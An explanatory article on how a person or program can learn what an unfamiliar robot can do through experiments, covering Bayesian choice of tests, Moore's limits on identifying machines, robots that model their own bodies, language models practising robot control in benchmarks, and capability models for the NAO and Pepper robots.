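# Discovering what an unknown robot or robot team can do by interacting with it

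## What it means to find out what a robot can do

To find out what an unknown robot can do, a person or a program experiments with it by setting it tasks, changing the conditions, recording the results, and building a model that predicts its behavior. The subject has roots in automata theory (the mathematics of simple step-by-step machines) and in the engineering practice of fitting equations to a device's inputs and outputs. It matters most when the people who live or work with a robot did not program it.

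Homes are becoming such places. Ghoshal (2026), in *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*, described the Nori A3, a San Francisco startup's $1,688 robot that learns tasks from its owner, so two A3s from the same batch may soon do quite different things. NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, has hands that sense touch and control the force of their grip, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Someone who unpacks a robot like these will want to know what each command makes it do, which chores it can finish and in which rooms, what it is trying to achieve when it stops in the hallway, and what it will do about a toy on the floor.

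Looking at a robot does not show what it can do. Khadke and Veloso (2017), in *Inferring Capabilities by Experimentation*, give the example of two iRobot floor cleaners, the Roomba and the Braava, which look similar and seem to do the same job. They write that the Roomba can clean carpets but not wet floors, while the Braava can do the opposite. In *Sweep and mop modes*, a page of the Braava 300 owner's manual, iRobot warns owners that the machine is not a vacuum and tells them to keep it off carpets. The names have since become a poor guide too, because iRobot (2025) announced a Roomba that both vacuums and mops, and that covers its wet roller when it meets carpet. A specification sheet helps a little more, since it lists the sensors and motors. But as Khadke and Veloso observe, how well a robot does a task depends on its programming, and an ordinary buyer cannot work that out from a parts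 list.

### Actions, capabilities, goals, policies and plans

The Roomba Combo j7, a vacuum with a mop pad that it can lower to the floor, is a convenient example because iRobot publishes what each software update changes. Its primitive actions are the basic commands its software can issue, such as turning a wheel, lowering the pad, spraying liquid, or running the suction. A capability is a result the robot can achieve by combining these commands through its own planning and control, such as removing dried coffee from a kitchen floor. A full description of a capability includes the conditions under which it works and how often it succeeds.

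Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, make the same distinction. In their account, actions are the choices a robot would have even before anyone gave it any skill. Capabilities come from the robot's algorithms and can change when the algorithms do, even if the actions stay the same.

The Combo j7 went through such a change in September 2023. According to iRobot's *Roomba® j Series Software Release Notes*, version 23.24 added SmartScrub, a feature that mops back and forth over stubborn stains, and iRobot offered it to existing owners. The robot needed no new parts, because its wheels could already turn both ways and its pad could already touch the floor. By iRobot's own measurement, the robot scrubs twice as deep on coffee and grime with SmartScrub as in its standard mode.

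A goal is the state the robot is trying to reach, such as a clean kitchen floor and a dry rug. A plan is a sequence of actions meant to reach the goal from a given starting point, such as leaving the dock, vacuuming the hall, mopping the kitchen and driving home. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action in each situation, including situations that don't arise in a particular plan. The 2023 update also changed part of the j7's policy, so that a robot that has trouble telling what kind of floor it is on stops mopping and only vacuums until it has finished the room. In October 2024 iRobot released another update, which changed the policy so that the robot stows its pad in situations where it was already able to but "wouldn't have previously".

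Knowing one of these things rarely gives an owner the others. A complete list of the j7's commands does not show whether it can remove a coffee stain. An owner who knows that it can remove one still cannot tell, as it rolls toward the kitchen, whether it is going to mop or taking a longer route back to its dock. Many plans can serve the same goal, and a single cleaning run reveals only one of the many plans that a policy could produce. For some robots, an observer could never determine the goal by watching, because several different goals lead to identical behavior. In principle, one could compute everything the robot can bring about from its full policy and a full account of how floors and furniture respond, but owners have neither.

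### What the learner sees and what it chooses

Khadke and Veloso call the investigator the learner and the robot under investigation the subject. The learner can be a person, a program or another robot. The subject is a black box if the learner can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot read its program. It is a gray box if the learner knows something about the inside, such as the form of the equations of motion, and has to work out the rest. The distinction is not sharp. For example, Verma and colleagues treat the robot's decision-making as a black box, but before the first test they give their learner a simulator that can run the primitive actions and a vocabulary of concepts that are already defined.

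Any model of a robot needs a notion of state, which is everything about the robot and its surroundings at one moment that affects what happens next. For a floor cleaner, that includes its position, its battery charge, the water left in its tank and the floor underneath it. Verma and colleagues write a robot as a triple (S, A, T), where S is the set of states, A is the set of primitive actions, and T is a transition function that takes a state and an action and gives the next state. A goal is a subset of S, and reaching any state in it counts as success. A policy is a function from S to A.

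A robot's raw states consist of coordinates, motor angles or pixels, which mean little to an owner who wants to know whether the cup is on the table. An abstraction function takes a raw state and returns the statements, in the owner's terms, that are true in it. Many raw states give the same statements, since a cup can be in many places and still be on the table. For a world of toy blocks, Verma and colleagues define block a as "on" block b when the two share the same horizontal coordinates and a is higher. They acknowledge that vocabularies can be inaccurate. Under this definition, a block held in mid-air above b would count as "on" it, and whatever the learner concludes about "on" will carry the same flaw.

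Robots also do not always do the same thing twice. Wheels slip and cameras misread, so a command that succeeded in a hallway on Monday may fail there on Tuesday. A model can allow for this with a probability distribution, which lists the possible outcomes and the probability of each. For example, a robot might finish a hallway 85 percent of the time, get stuck on the mat 10 percent of the time, and give up 5 percent of the time. A hallway without a mat would need a different distribution. Khadke and Veloso's models, which they fitted to the humanoid robots NAO and Pepper, hold a separate distribution for each combination of conditions and command. Verma and colleagues assume that every action has one certain result and that the learner sees the whole state. They present this as a foundation for harder cases, but it would be too simple for a robot mopping a real floor.

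The learner can gather data by passive observation, watching the subject in whatever conditions arise, or by active probing, choosing the conditions or commands itself. A query is a test chosen for what the response will reveal. Khadke and Veloso treat passive observation as equivalent to picking situations at random. If anything, this overstates how much passive observation reveals, because in a real home ordinary situations recur often, while the awkward ones, where the robot fails, may not arise for months.

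Evidence from outside robotics supports the same conclusion. Geng (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, asked large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to identify black boxes that were computer programs, formal languages or mathematical equations. The models did better when they could choose their own inputs, which let them try edge cases and revise their guesses. Geng then gave one model's inputs and results to another, and found that part of the benefit came from devising the tests, not just from the data.

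### Testing where candidate models disagree

Many of the methods for choosing queries follow the same loop. The learner keeps a set of candidate models of the subject, finds a query on which they predict different responses, and runs it. It then discards the candidates that predicted the wrong response or, if outcomes are random, shifts weight toward those that gave the observed response a higher probability.

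Suppose an owner has a new robot that vacuums and mops, and wants to know whether it will wet the rugs. In model A, the robot detects every kind of carpet and lifts its pad. In model B, it detects only thick carpet. In model C, it detects none, and a rug stays dry only by luck. The box lists a carpet sensor, so the owner gives C a weight of 10 percent and A and B 45 percent each. The owner can test the robot by laying either a thick rug or a thin one in its path. The probabilities below are invented for the example, and the weights are rounded.

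| Model | Starting weight | Chance that a thick rug stays dry | Chance that a thin rug stays dry | Weight if the thin rug stays dry | Weight if the thin rug gets wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: detects all carpet | 45% | 90% | 90% | 79% | 9% |
| B: detects thick carpet only | 45% | 90% | 20% | 17% | 74% |
| C: detects no carpet | 10% | 20% | 20% | 4% | 16% |

The thick rug is a poor first test because A and B predict the same thing about it. The most likely result, a dry rug, would leave each at 49 percent. The thin rug is a better test because A and B disagree about it. To update the weights, the owner multiplies each one by the probability that the model gave to the observed result, then rescales them to add up to 100 percent. If the thin rug stays dry, the products are 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 for A, 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 for B and 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 for C. They sum to 0.515, so A's new weight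 is 0.405 / 0.515, or 79 percent. A second dry thin rug would bring A to 94 percent. If the thin rug gets wet instead, B will have the largest weight, and the owner should switch to the thick rug, because B and C agree about thin rugs but differ over thick ones.

Information theory measures the difference between the tests in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The owner starts with 1.37 bits of uncertainty about which model is right. On average, the thin rug test removes 0.39 bits and the thick rug test removes 0.16. Khadke and Veloso use a related rule, choosing the query expected to leave the smallest error in the model. Verma and colleagues, whose problem has no chance outcomes, search for a starting state and a sequence of capabilities that would end differently under two candidate descriptions.

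The weights always add up to 100 percent, so if the robot detects carpet by its color and none of the three models includes this, the loop will still favor one of them. Which one it favors may depend on what rugs the owner had. A test can therefore be useful even when all the models predict the same result, because a different result shows that none of them is right. A software update during testing also makes the weights unreliable, since the earlier responses came from a program that the robot no longer runs.

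### What no series of tests can reveal

Even when the list contains the right model, the learner may be unable to single it out. Identifiability is whether the available kinds of observation could ever single it out, however many the learner collects. Suppose the owner only checks whether the rug is damp. A robot that lifts its pad over the rug and a robot that steers around it both leave it dry, so the owner could not tell them apart by checking more rugs, but could by watching the robot for a minute. Identifiability is a harder problem for machines that switch between different laws of motion, as a walking robot does whenever a foot lands.

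In 1956, Edward F. Moore used thought experiments on sequential machines to work out some basic limits on what tests can reveal. Such a machine has a finite number of internal states. It takes one input at a time, moves to another state by a fixed rule, and displays an output that depends on its state. The experimenter can send inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside. *Automata* (Calude and Calude, 2002) gives a modern statement of the results. Two states are indistinguishable if every possible sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both, so knowing which of the two the machine was in would not help predict its behavior. Merging all such states yields the smallest machine with the same behavior, which is the most detailed model a learner can hope to recover.

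Moore's other finding is less obvious, because it concerns a machine where, for any two states, some test can tell them apart. The machine has four states and accepts two inputs, 0 and 1.

| Current state | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Sending a 0 distinguishes state 1 from state 2, because the machine moves from 1 to 4 and displays a 1, or from 2 to 1 and displays a 0. Sending a 1 distinguishes state 1 from state 3 in the same way. Suppose the experimenter has only one copy of the machine, sees a 0 on the display, and wants to know which state it started in. If the first input is 0, machines that began in states 1 and 3 both end up in state 4 after displaying the same outputs, so no later input can tell them apart. If the first input is 1, the same thing happens to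 states 1 and 2, which both lead to state 3. The experimenter may still identify some starting states, since only a machine that began in state 2 displays a 0 after a first input of 0. But no experiment works for every starting state, because the input that distinguishes state 1 from state 2 destroys the evidence needed to distinguish it from state 3, and vice versa.

Once a physical robot has mapped a room or soaked a rug, it is no longer the same system the learner set out to test. A second identical copy solves this problem, as does a reset that returns the machine to its starting state. Simulators are valuable to learners in large part because they allow both.

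Moore also showed that no finite series of experiments can pick out a completely unknown machine from among all possible sequential machines. After any series, some other machine would have given the same responses so far but will behave differently at the next step. A robot that has carried out a thousand commands properly could contain a counter that changes its behavior on the thousand and first. To identify the machine, the learner must assume something about it, such as a maximum number of states. If the machine has at most n states and the learner can reset it to the same starting state, sequences of fewer than 2n inputs are enough to reveal any difference in behavior between two candidates. For a machine with two possible inputs and at most ten states, a learner who tried every sequence would run about half a million sequences of nineteen inputs each, and a household robot has far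 more states.

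## Working out what a robot's commands do

A ten-state machine requires half a million input sequences when the learner assumes almost nothing about it. A learner can assume much more about a robot's body. Most robots consist of rigid parts that meet at joints, and a motor that turns one part also moves everything attached beyond it. Using these assumptions, a learner can try to find out in a handful of movements which command moves which part.

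*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that learned the shape of its own body from the effects of its commands. The robot had eight motorized joints, each with a sensor to measure its angle, and two sensors for the tilt of its main body. Its program could command each motor to reach a given angle. The program was given the number of limbs, eight, but not how they were connected, and it considered any flat arrangement of them, including chains and branching trees. It used the joint sensors only to check that the motors had reached the commanded angles, and it inferred the body's shape only from how the main body tilted after each movement.

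### The estimation-exploration algorithm

Bongard and Lipson call their procedure the estimation-exploration algorithm. It alternates between two searches, one for models that explain the results so far (estimation) and one for tests on which those models disagree (exploration). On the four-legged robot, it worked as follows.

1. The robot makes an arbitrary movement and records how its body tilts.
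2. The program searches for 15 candidate bodies that would have tilted in the same way. It does so by trial and error in simulation, favoring candidates whose simulated tilt comes closer to the recorded one.
3. With the real robot at rest, the program tries out possible movements on the simulated bodies and looks for the one on which their predicted tilts differ most.
4. The robot makes that movement. The program adds the result to its records and goes back to step 2, where the candidates now have to explain every movement so far.
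5. After 16 cycles, the program takes the most accurate candidate and searches, again in simulation, for a sequence of movements that carries it forward. The robot then executes that sequence.

Step 3 follows the same principle as the choice between the thick and the thin rug. But the owner of the mopping robot could only adjust how likely each of three fixed models seemed. This program makes new candidates in every cycle, so it can recover if none of the first 15 was close. It cannot find a body outside the space it searches, such as one with nine limbs. Turing Learning, a later method for robot swarms, also improves models and tests at the same time.

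Bongard and colleagues tested whether choosing the movements made a difference by comparing the full algorithm with two versions that used random movements. In one, the robot made all 16 movements before the program began modeling. In the other, movement and modeling alternated as in the full algorithm, but the program picked each movement at random. Each of the three versions had 30 runs before the robot lost part of a leg and 30 after. All three used a similar amount of computation, roughly 250,000 simulations per run before the damage.

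| How the robot got its data | Runs that found the right arrangement of limbs | Mean error of the body model | Mean error in the length of the damaged leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random movements, then modeling | 7 of 30 | 9.6 cm | 5.6 cm |
| Random movements, alternating with modeling | 8 of 30 | 9.7 cm | 4.6 cm |
| Chosen movements, alternating with modeling | 13 of 30 | 7.3 cm | 2.2 cm |

Each version was run only 30 times, so the gap between eight successes and thirteen could be due to chance. The errors are stronger evidence because the drop in error before damage, more than 2 cm, is larger than the usual spread between runs of the same version. Alternating made little difference before damage unless the program also chose the movements.

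Even so, more than half of the runs with chosen movements ended with the wrong body. A robot that does not know its own shape cannot check the answer directly, but it can check whether its candidate models agree. Across the 30 runs, greater disagreement among the candidates went along with greater error in the best model, though the rank correlation was only moderate (0.425). Bongard and colleagues therefore took the run whose candidates agreed most and used its best model for walking. The result is usually described as a robot that learned its body in 16 movements, which slightly overstates it, because the model used for walking was selected from 30 runs with a total of 480 movements.

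Bongard and colleagues estimate that a robot that learns or recovers by physical trial and error needs hundreds or thousands of tests, so 480 is not obviously better for a single gait. The advantage of a model is that the robot can reuse it. The team used its model to plan 30 different gaits without moving the robot. Bongard told Scientific American that a damaged planetary rover that tried to recover by making huge numbers of movements "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff."

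### Damage, and a good model that predicts the wrong motion

The damage test began when the lower part of one leg came off. When a robot detects unexpected sensor readings, it restarts the cycle from the best model it already has. The program now kept the connections between limbs fixed and searched only for changes in their size, so it could model a shortened leg but not a bent one. The broken leg was 9.7 cm long, and the estimate of its length was off by 2.2 cm on average with chosen movements, less than half the error with random ones. The robot then planned a different gait for its damaged body and kept moving forward.

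The walking tests also exposed a problem that better modeling of the body would not have solved. The robot moved forward much more consistently with the 30 gaits the program had planned than with 30 random ones, but it did not end up where the model had predicted. Bongard and colleagues thought the most likely causes were friction and "kinematic bifurcations at symmetrical postures", both of which are hard to predict. A bifurcation here is a point where the motion can go one of two ways. A robot poised evenly between two legs may tip to either side depending on a tiny difference in leg length or foot grip, and the two resulting motions have little in common. A learner with a nearly correct model of the robot's body can therefore still be badly wrong about where a long sequence of commands will take the robot, especially if its feet keep landing and slipping.

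### Learning the effect of each command from video

Bongard's program could describe a body by listing its limbs. That is not possible for a soft robot, which bends everywhere and may have no joints to put a sensor in. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, dispense with the list. Their method, the neural Jacobian field, uses a camera image to predict how each point on the robot will move if the commands change slightly:

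δx = J(x, I) δu

Here x is a point on the robot, I is the image, δu is a small change in the commands, and δx is the distance and direction in which the point moves. J, the Jacobian, is a table with three rows, one for each dimension of space, and one column for each command. For a robot hand with 16 motors, it holds 48 numbers at every point. If the column for the fifth motor is all zeros at the tip of the thumb, that motor does not move the tip. The image matters because the same command has different effects in different postures. Turning a shoulder joint lifts the hand when the arm points forward, but swings it backward when the arm points straight up.

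To collect training data, Li and colleagues set up 12 cameras around the robot. A program sends a random command, waits for the robot to settle, and takes a picture with every camera. It then changes the command by a random amount and takes the pictures again, and standard software measures how far each part of the image has shifted. A neural network receives one camera's picture and the change in the command, and predicts the shift that another camera recorded. The network is adjusted to reduce its errors, so nobody has to label the parts of the robot or say which motor drives which finger. Each robot needs two to three hours of video for training, after which one camera is enough to control it.

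Li and colleagues tried the method on four machines. The errors in predicted motion below are for images of 640 by 480 pixels.

| Robot | Number of motors or air channels | Mean error in predicted motion | Mean error on reaching a target pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro, a rigid four-fingered hand | 16 | 1.3 pixels | 2.6° per joint, 3.7 mm per fingertip |
| 3D-printed hand driven by air pressure | 15 | 1.2 pixels | 5.0 millibars |
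| Soft platform that moves like a wrist | 4 | 3.6 pixels | 7.3 mm, with weights attached |
| Poppy Ergo Jr, a $270 educational arm | 6 | 6.8 pixels | 5.3 mm |

The Poppy arm has by far the worst predictions, because there is slack in its cheap motors, yet it could trace a square in the air to within 6 mm. The controller receives a new image about 12 times a second and corrects the error left by the last command, so a rough model is enough if it gets the direction of motion roughly right. The soft platform is an even clearer example. Li and colleagues made it tilt at rest by gluing a rod with 350 grams of weights to the top, and it still reached its target even though they did not retrain the network. Accurate control is therefore weak evidence of an accurate model. Bongard's robot was a harder test of its model, because it committed to a whole gait planned in simulation.

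The method also needs more prior knowledge than its description suggests, because a person must choose a safe range for each command before the random commands begin. Someone who has just unpacked an unfamiliar robot may not know what is safe. The program waits for the robot to settle before taking each picture, so the model covers where a part comes to rest but not how fast it gets there. The images must also show whatever determines the motion. Li and colleagues point out that an outside camera may not show whether a robot's leg is touching the ground, so the image may not be enough to predict what moving that leg will do. They suggest adding touch sensors.

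### Recovering the robot's description file

For a rigid robot, a learner can aim for a more compact description, like the file in which engineers commonly record a robot's body using the Unified Robot Description Format (URDF). *Extracting Semantics* (2026) describes this file as a graph whose nodes are the robot's rigid parts and whose edges are its joints, each marked as fixed, turning or sliding. Planning software uses the file to compute where the hand will be for any set of joint angles. The owner of an unfamiliar arm may not have the file, or may have one that is no longer accurate after a repair.

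*Analytic Robot Self-Model* (2026) presents a method for learning an arm's joint axes, the lines about which its parts turn, without a URDF file or the manufacturer's drawings or axis figures. The method needs three sets of images. The first shows the arm from several sides in one reference pose, the second shows it with a single joint moved from that pose, and the third with several joints moved at once. The method relies mainly on the second set to work out which parts each joint moves. If only one joint has turned, every part that changed place lies beyond that joint, and the way those parts moved reveals its axis. The images of the real arm, a JAKA model, came from ordinary color video without depth measurements, though the method also uses observations of the arm's tip and masks that separate the robot from the background. An operator had to describe the appearance of one nearly round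 part of another arm, the Panda, so that software could find it.

For an arm with a motor in each joint, moving one joint at a time is the obvious experiment, and few alternatives work better. But it assumes that each command moves only one joint. On Li and colleagues' soft platform, four motors twist four columns that share a rigid top, so running any one motor disturbs the whole structure, and there is no single axis for a learner to find.

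Other methods send no commands, but they learn only about the robot's structure. In *Discovering Morphology from Action Observation*, Bell, Oates and Matuszek used a program that watches an arm through a depth camera, with the aim of letting robots that have just met learn about each other. The program starts with no preference for any number of links. It reduces each frame to a few points along the arm, lists the ways those points could form a chain of links, discards very unlikely shapes, and ranks the rest by how often they recur from frame to frame. If the arm never bends its elbow, the program can't tell the elbow from a solid tube, whereas a learner that could send commands could try to bend it.

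*URDF-Anything+* (2026) goes further and produces a complete URDF file from a single photograph, including the position, axis and limits of each joint. It works on jointed objects in general. Because nothing moves in a photograph, it has to infer the joints from appearance, so it can't tell when a drawer has been glued shut. Even a correct file would leave most of an owner's questions unanswered. According to *Beyond URDF* (Klein-Seetharaman and Rakita, 2025), such files hold only basic information about a robot's geometry, its joints and the physics of its parts. An owner could use that information to compute how far an arm reaches, but not to predict what the robot's program will do when someone tells it to clear the table.

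### Language models that practice on a humanoid

The programs described so far started with a general model of a body and fitted the details. A large language model starts with whatever its training text contained about robots, and it can write code, try it and revise it. In November 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which presents AA-Robotics-Sim, a test of how well a model can control a robot this way. Each model attempts ten household and light industrial tasks using a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

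For each task, the model gets five practice episodes in a row, each in a new scene. Only the files it writes are kept, and these can be notes, code or instructions to itself. It then faces ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details, and starts each one from a fresh copy of those files. Full success earns 100 points, and partial progress earns fewer.

| Model | Mean score | Full successes in 100 episodes |
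|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package, and most models played the whole melody on a toy piano in most episodes. Astra never failed at the piano, the abacus or fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart, and those three tasks accounted for 30 of its 61 successes. The models together got five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and none of them finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

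These scores all come after practice, so on their own they do not show how much a model learned in five episodes and how much it already knew about humanoids. In somewhat older experiments at Anthropic, described in *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without practice. They gave each model a map of an L-shaped hallway and asked for the full list of commands to steer a four-legged robot through it, with no camera and no chance to correct the course. Without practice the models generally struggled. A few practice runs on the same hallway helped all of them, and Claude Mythos Preview needed only one. On a longer and harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 got through even once after twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models were learning a particular sequence of moves.

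Another of their experiments supports this. While models worked with a robot arm, the researchers deleted most of the history of the attempt, keeping only the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve. Only Claude Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. The other models had apparently not been building up knowledge of the arm that they needed later. AA-Robotics-Sim is a better test of whether models build up such knowledge, because the scenes change and only the files carry over. A list of moves that worked in one kitchen is of little use in the next, but a note on how far the robot travels for a given command would still apply.

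How well a model does also depends on what the testers tell it about the robot and what the robot's commands already handle. Berman and colleagues found that the models they tested could not control a humanoid without a pretrained controller to handle its balance. For the robot arm, they gave the models a cursor that could be placed on the camera image to identify the object at that point and its distance. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6 percent to 32 percent. In October 2026, the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* on tests in another simulated arena, RoboColiseum, whose organizers withheld one kind of information at a time. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its intended result, success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 percent and the average number of planning decisions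 rose from 16.7 to 35.6. Without a description of the gripper, the model might keep trying different poses for the hand.

A high score on AA-Robotics-Sim therefore shows that a model, with this interface and its own notes, found commands that work in rooms it had not seen. It does not show whether the model could predict what an unfamiliar command would do. A low score is also hard to interpret. The hands that dropped the laundry also played the piano, so the failure may have come from the difficulty of handling soft cloth, or from what the camera could see, and have little to do with whether the model knew which command moves which finger.

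The tester can also test the learner more directly, by asking for a prediction before the robot moves or by changing what the commands do without warning and seeing whether the learner notices, as Bongard and colleagues did when they shortened a leg. In one of Berman and colleagues' navigation tasks, the robot patrols between four points while its steering error steadily grows, and the model has to detect the error and compensate. In another, the model has to judge which gaps in a wall the robot can fit through. Opus 4.6 failed at this kind of judgment when it steered a real four-legged robot through an office. It noted that a small trash can was to the left of a crosshair drawn on the camera image and concluded that the way was clear. But the can was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of meters.

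## NAO and Pepper, and the conditions under which a robot succeeds

The same kick may work with a small ball and fail with a large one, so a learner needs to know when a command succeeds as well as what it does. Khadke and Veloso's learner has a robot attempt one task under varying conditions and estimates how likely each result is under each set of conditions. They tried the method on NAO, which plays robot soccer, and on Pepper, which they programmed to clear objects off a table.

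### A table of probabilities for each situation

The learner builds what Khadke and Veloso call a capability model, which takes the form of a Bayesian network. This is a diagram whose arrows run from each factor to the results it affects, together with tables of the probabilities. For kicking a ball, the model has these parts:

- Context: the size of the ball (small or large) and the turf (grass, synthetic or sand).
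- Command: the direction of the kick (left, middle or right) and where the ball lies in front of the robot (left side, middle or right side).
- Outcome: the direction in which the ball goes, or "none" if the robot misses it or makes no attempt.

A situation is a combination of a context and a command. Multiplying the numbers of options gives 54 situations, and the model holds a separate distribution over the four outcomes for each one. A query fixes only the factors the learner controls, such as the command and the ball; the others, such as the turf, depend on the surroundings. Since "none" covers both a missed kick and a ball the robot never noticed, the model can show that NAO fails with large balls but not whether the cause is its legs or its camera.

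### Choosing the next experiment

The learner keeps a probability distribution p(θ) over the possible values of all the numbers in the tables, θ, rather than committing to one set, and updates it after every experiment. Khadke and Veloso took this part of the method, including the rule for choosing queries, from earlier work on Bayesian networks in general. Tong and Koller, in *Active Learning for Parameter Estimation in Bayesian Networks*, describe the learner's starting beliefs, or prior, as a set of "imaginary samples". For a task that can only succeed or fail, a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely, amounts to one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Each real result adds one to its count, and the estimated probability of success is the success count divided by the sum of the two counts.

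To compare queries, the learner needs a measure of how wrong a model is. The method uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)]

P is the true distribution of outcomes, Q is the model's distribution, and the sum runs over every possible outcome v. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. It is asymmetric, and is larger when the model is overconfident than when it is too cautious. If a robot succeeds half the time and the model's estimate is 90 percent, the divergence is 0.51. If the robot succeeds 90 percent of the time and the model's estimate is 50 percent, it is 0.37.

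The learner does not know the true tables, so it averages over all those it considers possible:

Error(θ′) = Σ_o ∫ D_KL(P_θ(o) ‖ P_θ′(o)) p(θ) dθ

Here θ′ is the single set of tables the learner would use if it had to pick one, and o runs over the outcome variables. Kicking has only one of these, though the distance the ball travels could be a second. Tong and Koller show that the average of p(θ) makes this error as small as possible, and that smallest value is called the model error. The expected posterior error of a query q is then

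EPE(q) = E_θ E_outcome [ModelError(p′)]

where p′ is the learner's distribution after it has seen the outcome. Each E is an average, the inner one over the outcomes that a given set of tables predicts for q, and the outer one over the sets of tables themselves. The learner runs the query with the lowest expected posterior error.

In simple cases, the rule reduces to a short formula from Tong and Koller. The values below come from applying it to a task that either succeeds or fails, with a uniform prior and equally common situations.

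| Results so far in a situation | Expected drop in model error from one more try |
|---|---|
| None | 0.057 |
| 1 success | 0.031 |
| 2 successes, 1 failure | 0.014 |
| 3 successes | 0.013 |
| 99 successes, 99 failures | 0.00001 |

A learner that starts with no knowledge will try every situation once before it repeats any, and after that it will slightly prefer those with mixed results. This is sensible, but a person with a checklist would do much the same. The rule is more useful when the learner already knows the common situations well and the rare ones poorly. By the same formula, a try in an untested situation is worth more than another in the situation with 198 results, even if the untested one comes up a hundred times less often.

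Tong and Koller's experiments, on three standard networks unrelated to robots, fit this pattern. Active choice beat random sampling in all three when the learner started with fairly good background knowledge. With uniform priors, it gave a significant benefit in one network and a marginal benefit in the other two. It did worse than random sampling when the prior was confident but wrong about common cases and uncertain but right about rare ones.

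### Teaching NAO a known weakness

Nobody has the true table of probabilities for a real robot, so a learned model normally can't be checked against it. Khadke and Veloso solved this problem by writing the table themselves. In each experiment, the learner picked a situation, a program drew a direction at random from the known table, and NAO tried to kick the ball that way. They used one ball on synthetic turf, which left nine combinations of ball position and commanded direction.

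The active learner, which chose its own situations, approached the values in the known table faster than a learner given random situations. Khadke and Veloso show this in a pair of curves but do not say how many kicks the active learner saved. NAO also sometimes kicked in a different direction from the one it was told to, so the table they used to score the learners did not quite match the robot's real behavior.

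They then gave NAO a weakness that the learner's model had no place for. The robot could detect balls of any color but only one size, and it ignored the others. The learner started without ball size in its model and had a list of candidate factors to consider. To decide whether a candidate A matters in situation s, it computes how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about the outcome o:

I(o, A | s) = H(o | s) − Σ_a P(A = a) H(o | A = a, s)

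R(o, A | s) = I(o, A | s) / min[H(o | s), H(A)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and a runs over the values of A. The learner estimates all the probabilities from its records. I is the mutual information between the outcome and the candidate factor. Dividing it by the smaller of the two entropies puts R on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner adds the factor to the model if R passes a threshold in at least one situation.

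Suppose the learner keeps asking for a kick to the left, using small and large balls equally often, and NAO kicks every small ball left and ignores every large one. Without the ball's size, the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss. Knowing the size removes all the uncertainty, so R is 1. For the ball's color, R would be close to 0.

With few kicks, coincidences can produce the same result. Suppose a robot succeeds half the time whatever the ball's color, and the learner has data from two kicks with a yellow ball and two with an orange one in the same situation. The chance that both kicks with one color worked and both with the other failed, which makes R equal to 1, is one in eight. Over nine such situations, the chance of at least one coincidence is 70 percent. Khadke and Veloso's learner guards against this by ignoring any value of a factor that has occurred too few times in a situation.

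On the real NAO, the learner correctly identified ball size as a missing factor. It then discarded its probability estimates and restarted with the larger model, which from then on improved about as fast as a model that had included ball size from the beginning. In simulations where turf also mattered, finding both factors took more experiments, and each was harder to find than the one before. The test for a missing factor needs many kicks in the same situation, but the rule for choosing queries avoids repeating situations. Each added factor also multiplies the number of situations the learner has to cover.

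### Scoring what Pepper can pick up

For Pepper, the task was to pick up an object with a given arm. The objects were balls, boxes and cylinders, each in two sizes and two weights, which makes 12 types. Khadke and Veloso ran 70 experiments to fill in the model's tables, then did the same again in a second run. They turned the tables into a score for each type of object, using the formulas

Mismatch(c) = average over commands of D_KL(P_ref(outcome | command) ‖ P_θ(outcome | command, c))

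Score(c) = 1 / (1 + Mismatch(c))

where c is the context, here a type of object, and P_θ is the learned model. P_ref is a reference distribution that describes ideal performance, which for Pepper means success every time with either arm. A perfect robot scores 1.

Suppose Pepper picks up small, light boxes in 5 of 6 tries with its left arm. With a uniform prior, the estimated success rate is (5 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 0.75. The reference distribution assigns probability 1 to success, so the divergence is ln(1 / 0.75), or about 0.29. If the right arm does equally well, the average over both arms is also 0.29 and the score is 1 / 1.29, or about 0.78. If the right arm's estimated rate is only 0.25, the score falls to 0.54. Someone who can tell Pepper to use its left arm still gets the estimated success rate of 0.75, so the lower score is not a reason for them to keep boxes away from it.

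The score also does not show how many tries it is based on. After 74 successes in 98 tries, the estimate would again be 0.75 and the score 0.78, but the true rate would very probably lie between 66 and 83 percent. After six tries, the same calculation gives a range of 42 to 96 percent.

Khadke and Veloso called a type of object favorable if its score was above a threshold at the end of both runs. They then had a person and Pepper clear a cluttered table together. The person removed all but four objects, and Pepper had up to three tries at each of those. The person left objects at random in five rounds and left only favorable types in another five.

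| Objects left for Pepper | Objects cleared | Tries used |
|---|---|---|
| Any type | 9 of 20 | 44 |
| Favorable types only | 17 of 20 | 33 |

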